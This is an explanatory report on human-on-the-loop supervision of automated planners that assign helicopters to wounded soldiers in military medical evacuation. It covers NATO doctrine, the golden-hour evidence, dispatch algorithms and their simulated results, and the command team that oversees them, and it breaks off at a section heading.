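# Human-on-the-Loop Control of Autonomous Systems in Medical Evacuation, Defence and Emergency Response

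## What does it mean for a human to be on the loop, and how does medical evacuation work?

In human-on-the-loop control, a machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop or change what it does. The term covers air-defence batteries that fire on incoming missiles unless an operator stops them, teams of drones that divide a search area among themselves, and dispatch software that sends crews to emergencies without waiting for approval. It appeals to organisations that must make decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one, but still want a person to be accountable for the result.

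Military medical evacuation fits that description. A force in combat may have a handful of helicopters and far more wounded than they can carry at once, and somebody has to decide within minutes which aircraft picks up whom and which hospital it flies to. At present, a small staff with radios and databases makes these decisions. Researchers have written software that could make them instead, called planners, which assign aircraft, vehicles or people to tasks. A command team would jointly supervise the planner and be responsible for the operation.

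### One request, three kinds of control

Suppose a soldier is bleeding from an abdominal wound and a medic radios for a helicopter. Two are available, and the planner picks the nearer one.

With a human *in* the loop, the planner proposes the match, but the helicopter stays on the ground until an officer approves it. If the officer is busy with another call for four minutes, the soldier waits that long.

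With a human *on* the loop, the planner sends the order directly to the crew while the officer sees it at the same time, and the order stands unless the officer intervenes. Suppose the officer has just heard that fog has closed the valley, but the planner's latest weather report is from dawn. The officer can cancel the order or send the other aircraft if there is still time for the change to help. The intervention window is the time between learning of a machine's decision and the last moment at which a person can usefully change it. For a launch, it may last only a few minutes.

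With a human *out of* the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. The officer learns about the flight afterwards from a log. A system designed for on-the-loop control becomes out-of-the-loop whenever the data link fails, or whenever the supervisor is looking at eleven other missions while the time to intervene runs out.

Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes on-the-loop control as a person receiving updates from an unmanned agent and giving it guidance, but does not mention a power to stop it. Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, which applied the three labels to weapons, made the power to abort the defining feature. Docherty's definition is more useful here because an officer who can only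 offer suggestions does not seem to control a launch.

Before these labels came into use, Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, called the idea supervisory control. He described people "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs the moment-to-moment control. One attraction was that it tolerates slow communications. If the remote machine makes fast corrections locally, a communication delay no longer makes it unstable. The delay still slows the operator in assigning tasks and checking that the machine has finished them.

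In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale of automation. At step five the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. At step six it gives the human a limited time to veto, at step seven it acts and then informs the human, and at step ten it ignores the human. In-the-loop control is step five. On-the-loop control is roughly step six, plus cases of step seven where a person can still reverse the action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that one system can be at different steps for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

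This is why the three labels are too coarse to describe a system whose functions have different levels of human control. In an evacuation system, a human can be in the loop for launch, because a commander must authorise every take-off, and on the loop for routing, because software then steers the aircraft around reported air defences unless somebody objects. The wildfire system that Al-Husseini and colleagues simulated has a similar split. Its planner steers the surveillance drones move by move, but only recommends a drop point to the crew of the water-dropping helicopter, who fly there by normal firefighting procedures.

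In medical evacuation, a machine could control the allocation of aircraft to patients and hospitals, the flight itself, or triage, which is the ranking of patients by urgency. A supervisor's chance of catching and correcting an error depends heavily on which of these the machine controls. A bad allocation shows up on a map, and staff can often reverse it while the aircraft is on its way. A flight-control error close to the ground may leave only seconds to respond. A triage error can stay hidden for hours, because a patient ranked too low sets off no alarm and waits. Triage also feeds allocation, so a wrong ranking can lead to a bad allocation even when the planning itself is correct.

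### From injury to hospital

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2026) sets a planning timeline, called 10-1-2 (+2), that starts at the injury. Someone should control severe bleeding and keep the airway open within 10 minutes. This is usually a fellow soldier, because medics are often elsewhere. Emergency care that includes early resuscitation should follow within 1 hour, and surgery to save life, limb or function within 2 hours. The "+2" stands for further specialist care no more than two hours' travel from the first operation.

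The request for transport goes out by radio in a fixed format called the nine-line. According to the *NATO 9 Line Medical Evacuation (MEDEVAC) Request*, the first line gives the grid coordinates of the pickup site, and the second gives a radio frequency and call sign so that the crew can talk to the ground party on the way. The third gives the number of patients at each level of urgency, the fourth lists any special equipment needed, such as a hoist or ventilator, and the fifth gives the number of patients who need stretchers and the number who can walk. The later lines include enemy activity near the site and how the ground party will mark the site.

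The third line gives each patient's precedence, or urgency category, which has the most influence on who flies first. NATO's *Aeromedical Evacuation* (2020) explains that the categories exist because aircraft space is limited and the more urgent patients should go first. The time limits in the table below come from the US *Comparison of Medical Precedence Terminology*.

| Precedence | Condition of the patient | Limit, helicopter or ground ambulance | Limit, US Air Force fixed-wing aircraft |
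|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Needs immediate transfer to save life, limb or function | 1 hour | Immediate |
| Priority | Not in immediate danger, but needs treatment that is unavailable locally | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Routine | Needs further care and can accept a longer delay | 24 hours | 72 hours |

In *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making*, Fischer, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2025) also give the NATO standard as one hour for urgent patients and four for priority patients. In the wargame they built for the US Army's medical evacuation course, the urgent patient's hour runs from the casualty collection point to the first facility with surgery. Other NATO and US Army guidance differs. NATO's 2026 timeline does not distinguish by precedence, and its 2020 standard recommends that long-distance flights out of the theatre be ready to move within 12 hours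 for urgent patients and 24 for priority ones. An older US Army limit for urgent cases was two hours.

A patient's category can also change during the wait. In the US scheme, a priority patient who waits longer than four hours is expected to become urgent. People on the ground also have a reason to call every case urgent, because they want their friend out. Army instructors have long complained of this over-classification, and a planner that takes precedence directly from the request will repeat the error.

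In a centralised system the request reaches a patient evacuation coordination cell, a medical team that normally sits in the headquarters' operations centre. According to NATO's *Patient Evacuation Coordination Cell (PECC) Tasks and Responsibilities* (2026), the cell ranks the request against others, works out the type and number of vehicles or aircraft the patients need, chooses the destination, assigns the mission and gives it a tracking number. It then tells the receiving facility when to expect the patients, checks the route for restrictions and asks the operations staff for an armed escort. Of these duties, a planner would take over the choice of aircraft and destination.

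The cell commands no aircraft and cannot launch one. To send a helicopter forward to the wounded, it has to ask the operations and air staffs, which hold launch authority. NATO's *Allied Joint Medical Doctrine for Medical Evacuation* (2018) likewise normally places that authority in the executive chain of command, and the United States entered a reservation to keep command and launch authority over its own Army's medevac aircraft. The separation is sound because the medical staff represent the patient, while whoever authorises the launch is also risking a crew and an aircraft that other patients will need. A planner with full control of allocation would therefore still need human approval for take-off, unless commanders delegated that decision too.

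When communications are poor or the fighting moves too fast, NATO already allows a decentralised system in which casualties move along a pre-arranged route without direct guidance from headquarters. It prefers centralised evacuation where possible, because a centralised system can find the best option for each patient and track where everyone is. The same communication failures would cut a human supervisor off from planning software, so a force that relies on such software has to decide in advance what the software does when nobody can reach it.

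Medevac means moving patients in dedicated medical vehicles or aircraft with care on the way, while casevac means moving casualties in whatever vehicle is available, often with no medical care on board. In 2018 NATO accepted that casevac would happen but held that medical planners should leave it out of their calculations. By 2026 it was telling commanders that a large war might force them to use non-medical transport for everyone who does not critically need care in transit, with trains, buses and ferries carrying most patients. Such vehicles cannot display the protective medical emblem.

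A patient's journey often has several legs. At an ambulance exchange point, the patient moves from one vehicle to another, for example from an armoured ambulance to a helicopter that cannot safely fly further forward. Under US Army doctrine, quoted in The Company Leader (2022), units move these points often to avoid attracting enemy fire. Exchange points also complicate scheduling. In Fischer and colleagues' wargame, players may not leave patients alone at an exchange point, so an ambulance that arrives early must wait for the helicopter.

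The facilities at the end of each leg fall into roles of care:

- **Role 1** gives first treatment and resuscitation. Fischer and colleagues describe a typical one as two or three medical staff with limited equipment.
- **Role 2** adds surgery and blood products. Its most mobile form, Role 2 forward, can operate close to the fighting but has little capacity to hold patients afterwards, so it depends on somebody collecting them at once.
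- **Role 3** is a deployed hospital with specialists and a CT scanner.
- **Role 4** is definitive care, including reconstructive surgery and rehabilitation, normally in the patient's own country.

NATO permits staff to skip a role of care when the patient's condition or a facility's workload calls for it, and notes that the most appropriate facility may not be the closest. The wargame follows US Army doctrine and moves patients through Roles 1, 2 and 3 in order unless an instructor grants an exception. Given the same casualties and helicopters, planners built on these two rules would produce different flights.

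### The golden hour

R Adams Cowley, a trauma surgeon in Baltimore, popularised the phrase "golden hour" for the idea that badly injured people are much more likely to live if they reach definitive care within about an hour. In 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the one-hour limit policy in Afghanistan by ordering that helicopters deliver critically wounded troops to treatment within that time.

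The main military evidence is a before-and-after comparison. Russ Kotwal and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality of Combat Casualties*, examined the records of about 21,000 US casualties in Afghanistan. After the order, median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43, and the percentage killed in action, meaning those who died before reaching a treatment facility, fell from 16.0 to 9.9.

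Faster helicopters probably account for part of this large drop, but how much is hard to say because care on the ground and in the air was improving over the same years. The Joint Trauma System's *Interfacility Transport of Patients Between Medical Treatment Facilities* (2025), a US military guideline, cites evidence from Afghanistan that patients with critical care flight paramedics on board had a 66% lower risk of dying within 48 hours than patients with basic-level technicians. The crew's training may matter as much as the helicopter's speed. Civilian evidence that the hour itself matters is weaker still. Craig Newgard and colleagues (2010) followed 3,656 seriously injured patients in North America and found no association between ambulance service times and deaths in hospital.

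This evidence doesn't show a sudden drop in survival at sixty minutes. Someone with heavy internal bleeding may have much less than an hour, while someone with a broken arm has much more. The sensible reading is that speed saves some patients, mainly those bleeding where nobody can press on the wound, and that sixty minutes is a round number armies can plan around. Planning software that scored only the share of urgent patients delivered within the hour would give no credit for delivering a patient sooner once the hour had passed.

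Evacuation within an hour also depended on conditions that may not return. The Joint Trauma System attributes the rapid transport of those years to air superiority and many deployed medevac teams, and warns that future crews may have to care for patients with little prospect of moving them soon. Gath (2026), in *Conflict, CASEVAC, and the Golden Hour in the Age of Persistent Surveillance*, argues more broadly that Western evacuation doctrine still rests on assumptions from the "Global War on Terror".

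In Ukraine, a paramedic with the call sign "Kazhan" told DW, the German broadcaster, that the wounded used to arrive a few hours after being hit and now take days, as the zone that drones can reach has grown. A source told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the wounded usually wait six, eight or twelve hours on the battlefield, and sometimes several days. Armoured vehicles can hardly get through, and a doctor at a front-line hospital said that a marked ambulance "will be hit within 15 minutes". Soldiers quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation* described waits of weeks and occasionally months. *Drones hunt medics—so Ukraine sends robots that can’t be killed*, also from Euromaidan Press, describes three wounded men who waited more than a month before their side sent ground robots to fetch them.

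Robots have not made evacuation within an hour the norm again. One operator told the Kyiv Independent that a robot evacuation takes anywhere from about an hour to a full day, and a deputy battalion commander said that the machines fail to reach the positions four times out of five. All of this is testimony, which provides no median to compare with the 43 minutes from Afghanistan, and reporters tend to hear about the worst cases. Still, the accounts agree that evacuation is slower in Ukraine, and the difference they describe is between minutes and days.

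Armies have responded unevenly. US planners now put more weight on training and equipping medics to keep casualties alive for hours or days, according to Texas Standard, a public radio programme. NATO kept its timeline in the July 2026 doctrine but allows that enemy action or scattered forces may make it unachievable, in which case the medical adviser must explain the risk to the commander. Hungary entered a formal reservation, stating that the timelines are "realistically NOT achieveable" in a large war against a technically advanced enemy and that treating them as near-mandatory is very risky. The Ukrainian accounts suggest that Hungary is right about that kind of war.

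### Why allocation is hard

Where helicopters can fly, there are seldom enough of them. One scenario in the wargame, modelled on the war in Ukraine, gives players six helicopters and 32 ground vehicles to serve nine collection points that open and close as the front moves. Fischer and colleagues report that students on the course regularly struggle with the trade-off between speed and coverage. Sending the nearest aircraft gets a patient to surgery soonest, but it removes the aircraft that was covering everyone else nearby.

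In an invented example, a valley lies 15 minutes' flight from a northern helicopter and 45 minutes from a southern one. Loading takes 5 minutes, and the flight from the valley to surgery takes 20. A call comes in for a priority patient, who has a four-hour limit. The northern helicopter would deliver that patient in 40 minutes and the southern one in 70.

The southern helicopter turns out to be the better choice for the first call, although the northern one looks like the obvious choice. Twenty minutes after the northern helicopter takes that call, a second comes from the same valley for an urgent patient with a one-hour limit. The northern helicopter has just finished loading the first patient. Even if it turned straight round at the hospital, it would deliver the urgent patient 65 minutes after the second call, and the southern helicopter would take 70, so both would miss the limit. If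 the southern helicopter had taken the first call, the priority patient would have arrived half an hour later, still far inside the four-hour limit, and the urgent patient would have reached surgery in 40 minutes.

But if the second call never comes, the priority patient has spent an extra half hour in pain for nothing. Or the call might come from the south while the southern helicopter is away. The best helicopter to send to the first call depends on where the next casualties are likely to be, which a planner can only estimate. An officer on the loop who sees the software pass over the nearer helicopter has a few minutes to decide whether the apparent mistake is real.

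## How does a planning algorithm choose which helicopter to send?

The simplest rule is to send the nearest free helicopter. Jenkins (2019), in *Strategic Location and Dispatch Management of Assets*, describes this as the US military's usual practice. It is a greedy policy, meaning it picks the best option for the present request and ignores later ones. It needs no forecast, and anyone can check it on a map, but it fails in cases like the valley above. Planners try to avoid this by including the estimated harm to later patients when they score each possible choice.

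Graves, Jenkins and Robbins (2021) list several decisions that shape an evacuation system, including where to locate units, when to relocate them and which one to dispatch. Location and dispatch need different mathematics because staff make these decisions on different timescales. They decide where to base aircraft before an operation or between its phases, but choose which one to send within minutes of a radio call, without knowing what the next call will be.

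### Where to base the helicopters

Jenkins treats the placement of bases and helicopters as an integer programme, a problem of making yes-or-no and whole-number choices to maximise a score within set limits. The choices are whether to open a base at each possible site in each phase of the war, and how many helicopters to put there. The score is expected coverage, roughly the share of casualties within range of a free helicopter. The calculation allows for the chance that one or more of the helicopters in range are already busy.

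Commanders also want few bases, and they don't want to move them often. Jenkins caps both numbers, finds the plan with the best coverage under those caps, and then repeats the calculation with different caps. The test case was an invented war in Azerbaijan with 29 possible base sites, 122 clusters of casualties and five phases. With six helicopters, one base at a time and one move during the whole deployment, the best plan covered 51.6% of demand. Allowing a second move raised that to only 51.8%, while allowing a second base raised it to 70.5%.

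A computer solved each version of the basing problem in under ten seconds, which is faster than anyone needs. Staff have time to read, debate and approve a basing plan before anything moves, so humans can stay in the loop for this decision. The pressure to let software act by itself comes from dispatch decisions.

### Whom to send now

Most dispatch planners use a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has a *state* (which helicopters are busy, who is waiting), a set of *actions* (send this one, send that one, hold), a *reward* for each action, and probabilities for what happens next. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier events. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) notes that researchers have used the method extensively for civilian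 ambulances.

The value of a state s is the best total reward that anyone can expect from it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A greedy policy maximises R and ignores the second term. A planner that includes it will choose a slightly worse result for the present patient if that leaves the helicopters better placed for later patients.

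Keneally's (2014) thesis, *A Markov Decision Process Model for the Optimal Dispatch*, applied this to military helicopters and led to a 2016 paper with Matthew Robbins and Brian Lunday. The model covered four provinces in southern Afghanistan, with one helicopter in each. Two of the provinces, Helmand and Kandahar, had the hospitals and about 92% of the casualties. The model's state recorded a number for each helicopter, either zero if it was idle or the number of the province it was serving. Getting an urgent patient to hospital within 60 minutes of the request earned 10 points, and a priority patient earned 1. Routine patients and late deliveries earned nothing.

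Keneally solved the problem by value iteration. The method starts with a value of zero for every state, applies an equation like the one above to all of them, and repeats until the values settle, which took 29 rounds here. (Keneally's version maximises the average reward over time, so it has no γ.) When all four helicopters are idle, the resulting policy sends the nearest one to any urgent or priority patient. For a routine patient in Helmand, however, it sends the helicopter from Nimroz, the quiet province next door, and for one in Kandahar it sends the helicopter from Zabul. This keeps the helicopters in the two violent provinces free for patients who are worth points.

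The time limit that headquarters sets can also affect which helicopter the policy sends. When Keneally changed it from 60 minutes to 90, the Kandahar helicopter went back to collecting its own routine patients, because the Zabul helicopter could now cover an urgent call in Kandahar within the limit.

The policy's dispatch rules are more convincing than its reported gain, which looks too large. Keneally reports a long-run score of 0.191 for the optimal policy and 0.134 for the nearest-helicopter rule, a gap of more than 40%. But requests in this scenario arrive about every five and a half hours, so a helicopter is seldom unavailable when needed. When one is, the substitute does almost as well. An urgent call in Helmand earns an average of 9.12 points with the nearest helicopter and 8.75 with the one from Nimroz.

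### When the problem gets too big to solve exactly

Keneally's model has at most 625 states because each of its four helicopters has five possible entries. With ten provinces and ten helicopters, the same formula gives about 26 billion states, even without including a queue of waiting patients.

For this reason, Rettke, Robbins and Lunday (2016) used approximation in *Approximate dynamic programming for the dispatch of military medical evacuation assets*. In this family of methods, the software simulates many casualties and fits a formula that estimates the value of a state from a few features, such as which helicopters are free, how soon the busy ones will finish and how urgent the waiting patients are. It then dispatches according to the estimates, simulates again and refits the formula. Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2018), in *Examining military medical evacuation dispatching policies*,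 studied problems small enough to solve exactly, but replaced the all-or-nothing time limit with a reward that falls as time passes.

Small problems provide a check on approximate methods because their true optimum is known. *Approximate dynamic programming for the aeromedical evacuation dispatching problem* estimates values by grouping similar states, and Jenkins reports that its policies came within 1% of the optimum on small cases. Wooten, in *Examining How Standby Assets Impact Optimal Dispatching Decisions*, got within 2.62% in a scenario set in Iraq with an extra helicopter on standby. Approximation seems to lose little performance where the loss can be measured, but it is harder to know whether that holds for large problems.

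Jenkins's own dispatch model adds two options that a real dispatcher has. The planner can queue a request even when a helicopter is free, or refuse it, in which case the patient goes by casevac. Queuing makes sense when the only free helicopter is far away and a closer one is about to finish. Refusing makes sense, under the model's scoring, when a routine patient would take the last helicopter out of an area that produces many urgent requests.

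The main test used the Azerbaijan scenario, with requests arriving every 30 minutes on average and 70% of them urgent. A policy that estimated values with a small neural network earned 24% more reward than the nearest-helicopter rule. The table gives the results for the Army's current Black Hawk.

| Patients | Mean response time, nearest helicopter | Mean response time, neural network | Refused, nearest helicopter | Refused, neural network |
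|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.55 hours | 0.90 hours | 33.9% | 7.1% |
| Priority | 3.43 hours | 0.79 hours | 35.0% | 76.7% |
| Routine | 17.83 hours | 0.83 hours | 39.7% | 89.0% |

The response times cover only the patients who flew. The neural network turned away three out of four priority patients, so the excellent response times for that category describe only the remaining quarter. The refusals follow from the reward, which gave a priority patient a tenth of the weight of an urgent one and a routine patient a hundredth, with no penalty for refusing a patient. This may well be the right trade-off, since far more urgent patients got a helicopter. But a command team that saw only the response times would think that patients in every category were better off.

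The gain also depends on how intense the fighting is. With a request every ten minutes, the neural network scored between 167% and 347% higher than the nearest-helicopter rule, depending on where the casualties fell and how urgent they were. With a request every 50 minutes, its score ranged from 2% higher to 26% lower. Jenkins attributes the losses to poor tuning and concludes that the nearest-helicopter rule is probably optimal in a low-intensity conflict. Staff who distrust the planner can therefore switch to that rule on a quiet day with little loss in performance, but the loss could be large during an offensive.

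In a later chapter, Jenkins lets the planner divert a helicopter to a more urgent patient when it is already on its way to a less urgent one. With a request every 40 minutes, this planner reduced the mean time for urgent patients to 48.1 minutes, from 56.2 under the nearest-helicopter rule, while priority patients waited about a minute longer. Adding diversion to the nearest-helicopter rule, without forecasting, reduced the mean time for urgent patients to 53.4 minutes.

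### Handing patients over at sea

In *Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms*, Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer address a harder version of the problem, in which two helicopters each carry the patient part of the way. Their scenario is a large battle across the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Oahu. The forward helicopter is on Kauai, while the rear helicopter and the Role 3 hospital, Tripler, are on Oahu. Three military ships travel between the islands at 8, 10 and 43 knots for reasons unrelated to the evacuation.

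Patients arrive at random at one of eight Role 1 or Role 2 sites. When one needs to move between the islands, the planner chooses among five actions and decides when each helicopter should take off. The forward helicopter can hand the patient to a second helicopter on any of the three ships or at Wheeler Army Airfield on Oahu, or it can fly all the way to Tripler. An exchange takes time and may delay the patient on board, but it gets the forward helicopter back to Kauai sooner for the next casualty there.

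For each helicopter, the state records the current delay on its missions, the chance that it will break down and need replacing, and how heavily it has flown so far. It also records the request under consideration.

The model is *semi*-Markov because the time between decisions varies. An ordinary Markov decision process does not account for how long each step lasts. Here, a step lasts as long as it takes to resolve a request, a period called the sojourn time. A long flight to Tripler and a short hop to a ship are each one action, but more people get wounded during the long flight, and they wait while the helicopter is away.

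Rewards depend on t, the minutes since injury or, for a transfer, since a Role 2 team stabilised the patient:

R(t) = max( exp(−(t/a)⁷), 1 − m × t )

The first part is a survival curve that stays near 1 for a while and then drops steeply. The second is a straight line that falls from 1. For a transfer, a is 125 and m is 0.0042. For a new casualty at the point of injury, a is 63 and m is 0.0063, so the reward falls sooner. The greedy policy in the study counts only the current transfer. The planner adds the rewards for new casualties the helicopters collect before the next transfer decision, and those rewards shrink if the helicopter is late.

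### A worked example with two helicopters

Suppose two helicopters, A and B, are available, and one stabilised patient needs a transfer that would take A 60 minutes and B 90. There is a 0.6 probability that a new casualty will then appear, whom the other helicopter must collect. A would deliver the casualty in 45 minutes and B in 80. These times are invented, but the rewards come from the formula above, with one patient per request.

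| Choice | Reward for the transfer | Reward for the new casualty, if there is one | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send A | 0.994 (A, 60 minutes) | 0.496 (B, 80 minutes) | 0.994 + 0.6 × 0.496 = 1.29 |
| Send B | 0.905 (B, 90 minutes) | 0.910 (A, 45 minutes) | 0.905 + 0.6 × 0.910 = 1.45 |

A greedy policy compares 0.994 with 0.905 and sends A. The planner sends B.

Sending B instead of A gives up about 0.09 for certain but gains about 0.41 if the casualty appears. The break-even probability is therefore 0.09/0.41, or about 0.22, and B is the better choice when the casualty is more likely than that to appear.

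A commander should override the planner when new information is strong enough to push the probability below the threshold, and most hunches aren't. If the commander has just learned that the fighting has stopped, the probability is close to zero, and it is right to send A instead. If the commander only suspects that things are calming down, and would put the chance at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the planner's choice is still correct.

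### Reward is not survival

B's score of 0.496 for the late casualty comes from the straight line, which represents clearing the battlefield. Al-Husseini and colleagues include it because units that still have their wounded with them cannot manoeuvre freely. The survival curve gives only about 0.005 at 80 minutes, so the score does not mean that the casualty has an even chance of living. The formula takes whichever part is larger, so once the straight line is higher, the patient's chance of survival no longer affects the score. A transfer that takes 150 minutes, for example, scores 0.37, although the survival curve has fallen to about 0.03.

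A commander who cared only about survival would drop the straight line. In the example, this lowers the break-even probability from 0.22 to about 0.10, so it would be worth holding A back even when the chance that someone else will be hit is much lower. Both positions are defensible, but they lead to different choices of helicopter. A commander who disagrees with the built-in balance needs a way to change the planner's goals, and whether one exists depends on the interface.

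The paper's constant of 63 for new casualties may be a misprint, because its plotted curve passes through 0.9 at 60 minutes and 0.5 at 80, which fits a value of about 83. With 83, the break-even probability is about 0.18, and removing the straight line hardly changes it. Sending B remains the better choice at 0.6 in every version, so the example's conclusion holds, but the exact thresholds are less certain.

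The shape of the curve is also an assumption. On the transfer curve, survival falls from about 90% at 90 minutes to about 50% at two hours, but the golden-hour evidence doesn't show such a sharp drop. A planner that uses this curve will give the highest priority to patients who are about to reach the drop.

### Searching through simulated casualties

The calculation is easy with one possible future casualty, but in the Hawaii scenario 32 requests arrive over 24 hours, and each choice changes which helicopters are free for the next request. Al-Husseini and colleagues found this too complicated to express as a closed formula, so their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tests choices in simulated futures and records how well each one does.

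The search starts from the present situation, with a branch for each of the five actions. Each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. The software repeats the same cycle many times:

1. It walks down the tree, at each fork taking the branch with the highest value of (average reward so far) + c × √(log(visits to the fork) / visits to the branch). The second term is large for branches that it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring them. The constant c, set to 1 here, controls how much.
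2. When it reaches a situation that it hasn't seen before, it adds it to the tree.
3. It plays out the rest of the period with a quick rule that picks exchange points by distance alone.
4. It takes the total reward and updates the averages on every branch that it passed through.

Promising actions get most of the visits, and after enough cycles their averages become reliable.

A single simulated future could skew the search, for example by containing an unusual burst of casualties on Kauai. The planner therefore generates ten separate streams of requests, each covering ten simulated hours, and grows a tree for each. It adds up the scores for each first action across the ten trees and picks the action with the highest sum. This protects against bad luck in one stream but not against a bad casualty forecast, because all ten streams come from the same forecast. If the forecast puts the fighting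 on the wrong island, the error will affect all ten trees.

### What the simulations found

Al-Husseini and colleagues ran 20 simulations for each combination of settings. The planner with ships earned 35% more reward than the same planner without ships, and 40% more than the greedy policy.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the ships. Without them, the planner beat the greedy policy by 10–15%, and only when the researchers varied three of the five casualty and aircraft settings. Going by the two headline figures, the advantage was even smaller, about 4%. The published comparison covers only the planner with ships, the planner without them, and one greedy policy, so it can't fully separate the value of having the ships from the value of planning well with them. The 40% figure therefore overstates the benefit of better software alone.

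How much the ships help also depends on where casualties occur and how fast the aircraft are. When Kauai had no more casualties than Oahu, the planner never used the ships. They improved results once casualties on Kauai exceeded those on Oahu by about 25%, and at 40% the planner sent more than 95% of transfers through them. The other experiments used the 40% imbalance by default, so most of the results come from conditions that favour the ships. With 30% more casualties than normal, the ships halved response times for the old UH-1 helicopter but cut them by only about 15% for two much faster designs.

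Where the imbalance was large, the planner brought response times on the two islands almost level, which a greedy rule could not do. Without the ships, those times differed by up to hundreds of minutes in some settings. The planner made the Oahu helicopter's patients wait a little longer so that the Kauai helicopter's patients waited much less. Above about 120% of the normal casualty load, total reward fell under every policy because there were too few aircraft.

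### The exercise in Hawaii

On 11 October 2023 the researchers tested the exchange with real helicopters during a larger Army exercise. An HH-60M, the medical version of the Black Hawk, picked up a manikin near Wheeler Army Airfield, flew out to sea and lowered it by hoist to an Army supply ship moving at five knots about ten miles south of Honolulu. A second HH-60M collected the manikin and took it to Tripler. The planner had supplied the take-off times, which command posts at the airfield and on the ship kept as a checklist.

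The second helicopter reached the ship three minutes after the first one left. The trip took 76 minutes from the request to arrival at the hospital, including 16 minutes lost to other ships' traffic. When the first helicopter fell behind, the system automatically delayed the second one's take-off by the same amount. The times were close to those in the simulation, and the exercise led to a recommendation to add the technique to the Army's evacuation manual.

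This is good evidence that crews can do the handover and that the planner can time it. The exercise was a much weaker test of how well the planner chooses between helicopters. There was only one patient and one ship, and nobody else needed the helicopters, so the exercise lacked the scarcity that makes allocation hard. Both helicopters took off from the same airfield on Oahu, not from separate islands. The pickup point and the hospital were also on Oahu, so a direct flight would surely have been quicker, and the trip out to sea was there to test the handover. No second flight followed a greedy policy for comparison. The crews had also trained for months and faced no enemy fire, and the patient was a manikin, so its condition could not worsen during a hoist.

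Al-Husseini and colleagues also report no test of whether anyone in the command posts would notice a wrong position or an outdated forecast in the planner's data and correct the plan in time.

### What the models leave out

All the gains reported here come from simulated casualties. Keneally placed the casualty clusters using maps and personal combat experience, because the real data were restricted. Jenkins used an Army training scenario. Both assumed that requests arrive at a steady average rate, which Jenkins argues is reasonable within a particular season and time of day. A major attack, when the planner would matter most, would break that assumption.

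The planner in Hawaii also assumes that it has complete and correct information about every aircraft and ship. Al-Husseini and colleagues acknowledge that this requires regular communication, and they recommend models that can work with partial information when communication fails. The medevac training simulation by Fischer and colleagues already hides some information from its players. If a position report is missing, a dispatch planner could issue an order based on where a helicopter was half an hour ago, with no warning that the position is out of date.

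These models oversimplify hospitals. Keneally's model sends every patient to the nearest hospital and treats all hospitals as equally capable, and Jenkins's basing model assumes that hospitals never fill up. An officer who learns that a hospital's operating theatres are full cannot enter that information into the planner, even though it would change the plan.

Planning models represent enemy action mostly as delay. Keneally included the time a medevac helicopter spends waiting for an armed escort, and Dennie, in *The Impact of Threat Levels at the Casualty Collection Point*, studied how danger at the pickup site affects dispatch. But an enemy who notices that helicopters always use the same ship can attack it, and a model can't predict this if it assumes that casualties arrive at random regardless of what the planner does.

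Over-classified requests would also defeat Keneally's policy of saving the closest helicopter for urgent patients, because the model does not account for errors in precedence. Keneally notes that Laura McLay and Maria Mayorga had already studied classification errors in civilian ambulance dispatch, so the model can be extended to include them.

### How long planners take

A planner that computes for five minutes may use up all the time a supervisor has to intervene. Most of these planners avoid this by computing their policies beforehand. On Keneally's laptop, finding the first policy took about 21 seconds and each later one took under a second, but simulating the missions to estimate the rewards took nearly seven minutes per helicopter. Jenkins's neural network took between 26 minutes and about four and a half hours to produce a policy, depending on the settings. A simpler method took between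 2 and 44 minutes but gave worse results. Jenkins used a workstation that is now old, so current machines should be faster.

Once the policy exists, choosing a helicopter is nearly instantaneous, so the officer gets the full window. But the policy is computed for a specific situation. If a hospital closes or a base comes under fire, the staff probably have to compute a new one, and until it is ready the system keeps sending orders based on the old one.

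Tree search instead makes a new plan for each request, so it can use the latest positions and delays, but the patient has to wait while it runs. It can be stopped at any moment and return the best answer found so far, which is useful when a dispatcher needs a quick decision. Al-Husseini and colleagues don't report how long their search took, or how much worse its choices become when it is stopped early.

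## What does the command team do, and how much can it supervise?

A fast planner leaves people more time to check its orders, but no one person has all the information needed to do so. Fischer and colleagues built a wargame, the Medical Evacuation Wargaming Initiative, in which students on the Army's medevac course take positions found in a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers.

### Who sits in the team

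The brigade surgeon is the senior medical authority and has to keep the whole system running. A surgeon who attends the commander's briefings may know that an attack will start at dusk on the northern road, which a casualty forecast based on past requests would miss.

Patient regulators track every patient's location and condition. According to Fischer and colleagues, the course's instructors consider this one of the hardest tasks and a known weakness in real units. A regulator who has just spoken to a hospital may know that its only surgical team has been operating for 18 hours, or that a patient listed as priority is getting worse.

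Aviation platoon leaders control the helicopters. They know how long each crew has been flying, how much fuel is left, and whether a landing zone that looks clear on the map has wires across it. The infantry and armoured battalions have their own ground ambulances, and the people who run them know which bridges are down. In the wargame's European scenario, another group of students runs the medical company that serves as the Role 2 facility.

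Software could use most of this information if somebody typed it in, but people in a busy headquarters often won't. The team therefore needs a quick way to pass a fact from the person who hears it to the person who can change the plan.

### Thirty-two students without a planner

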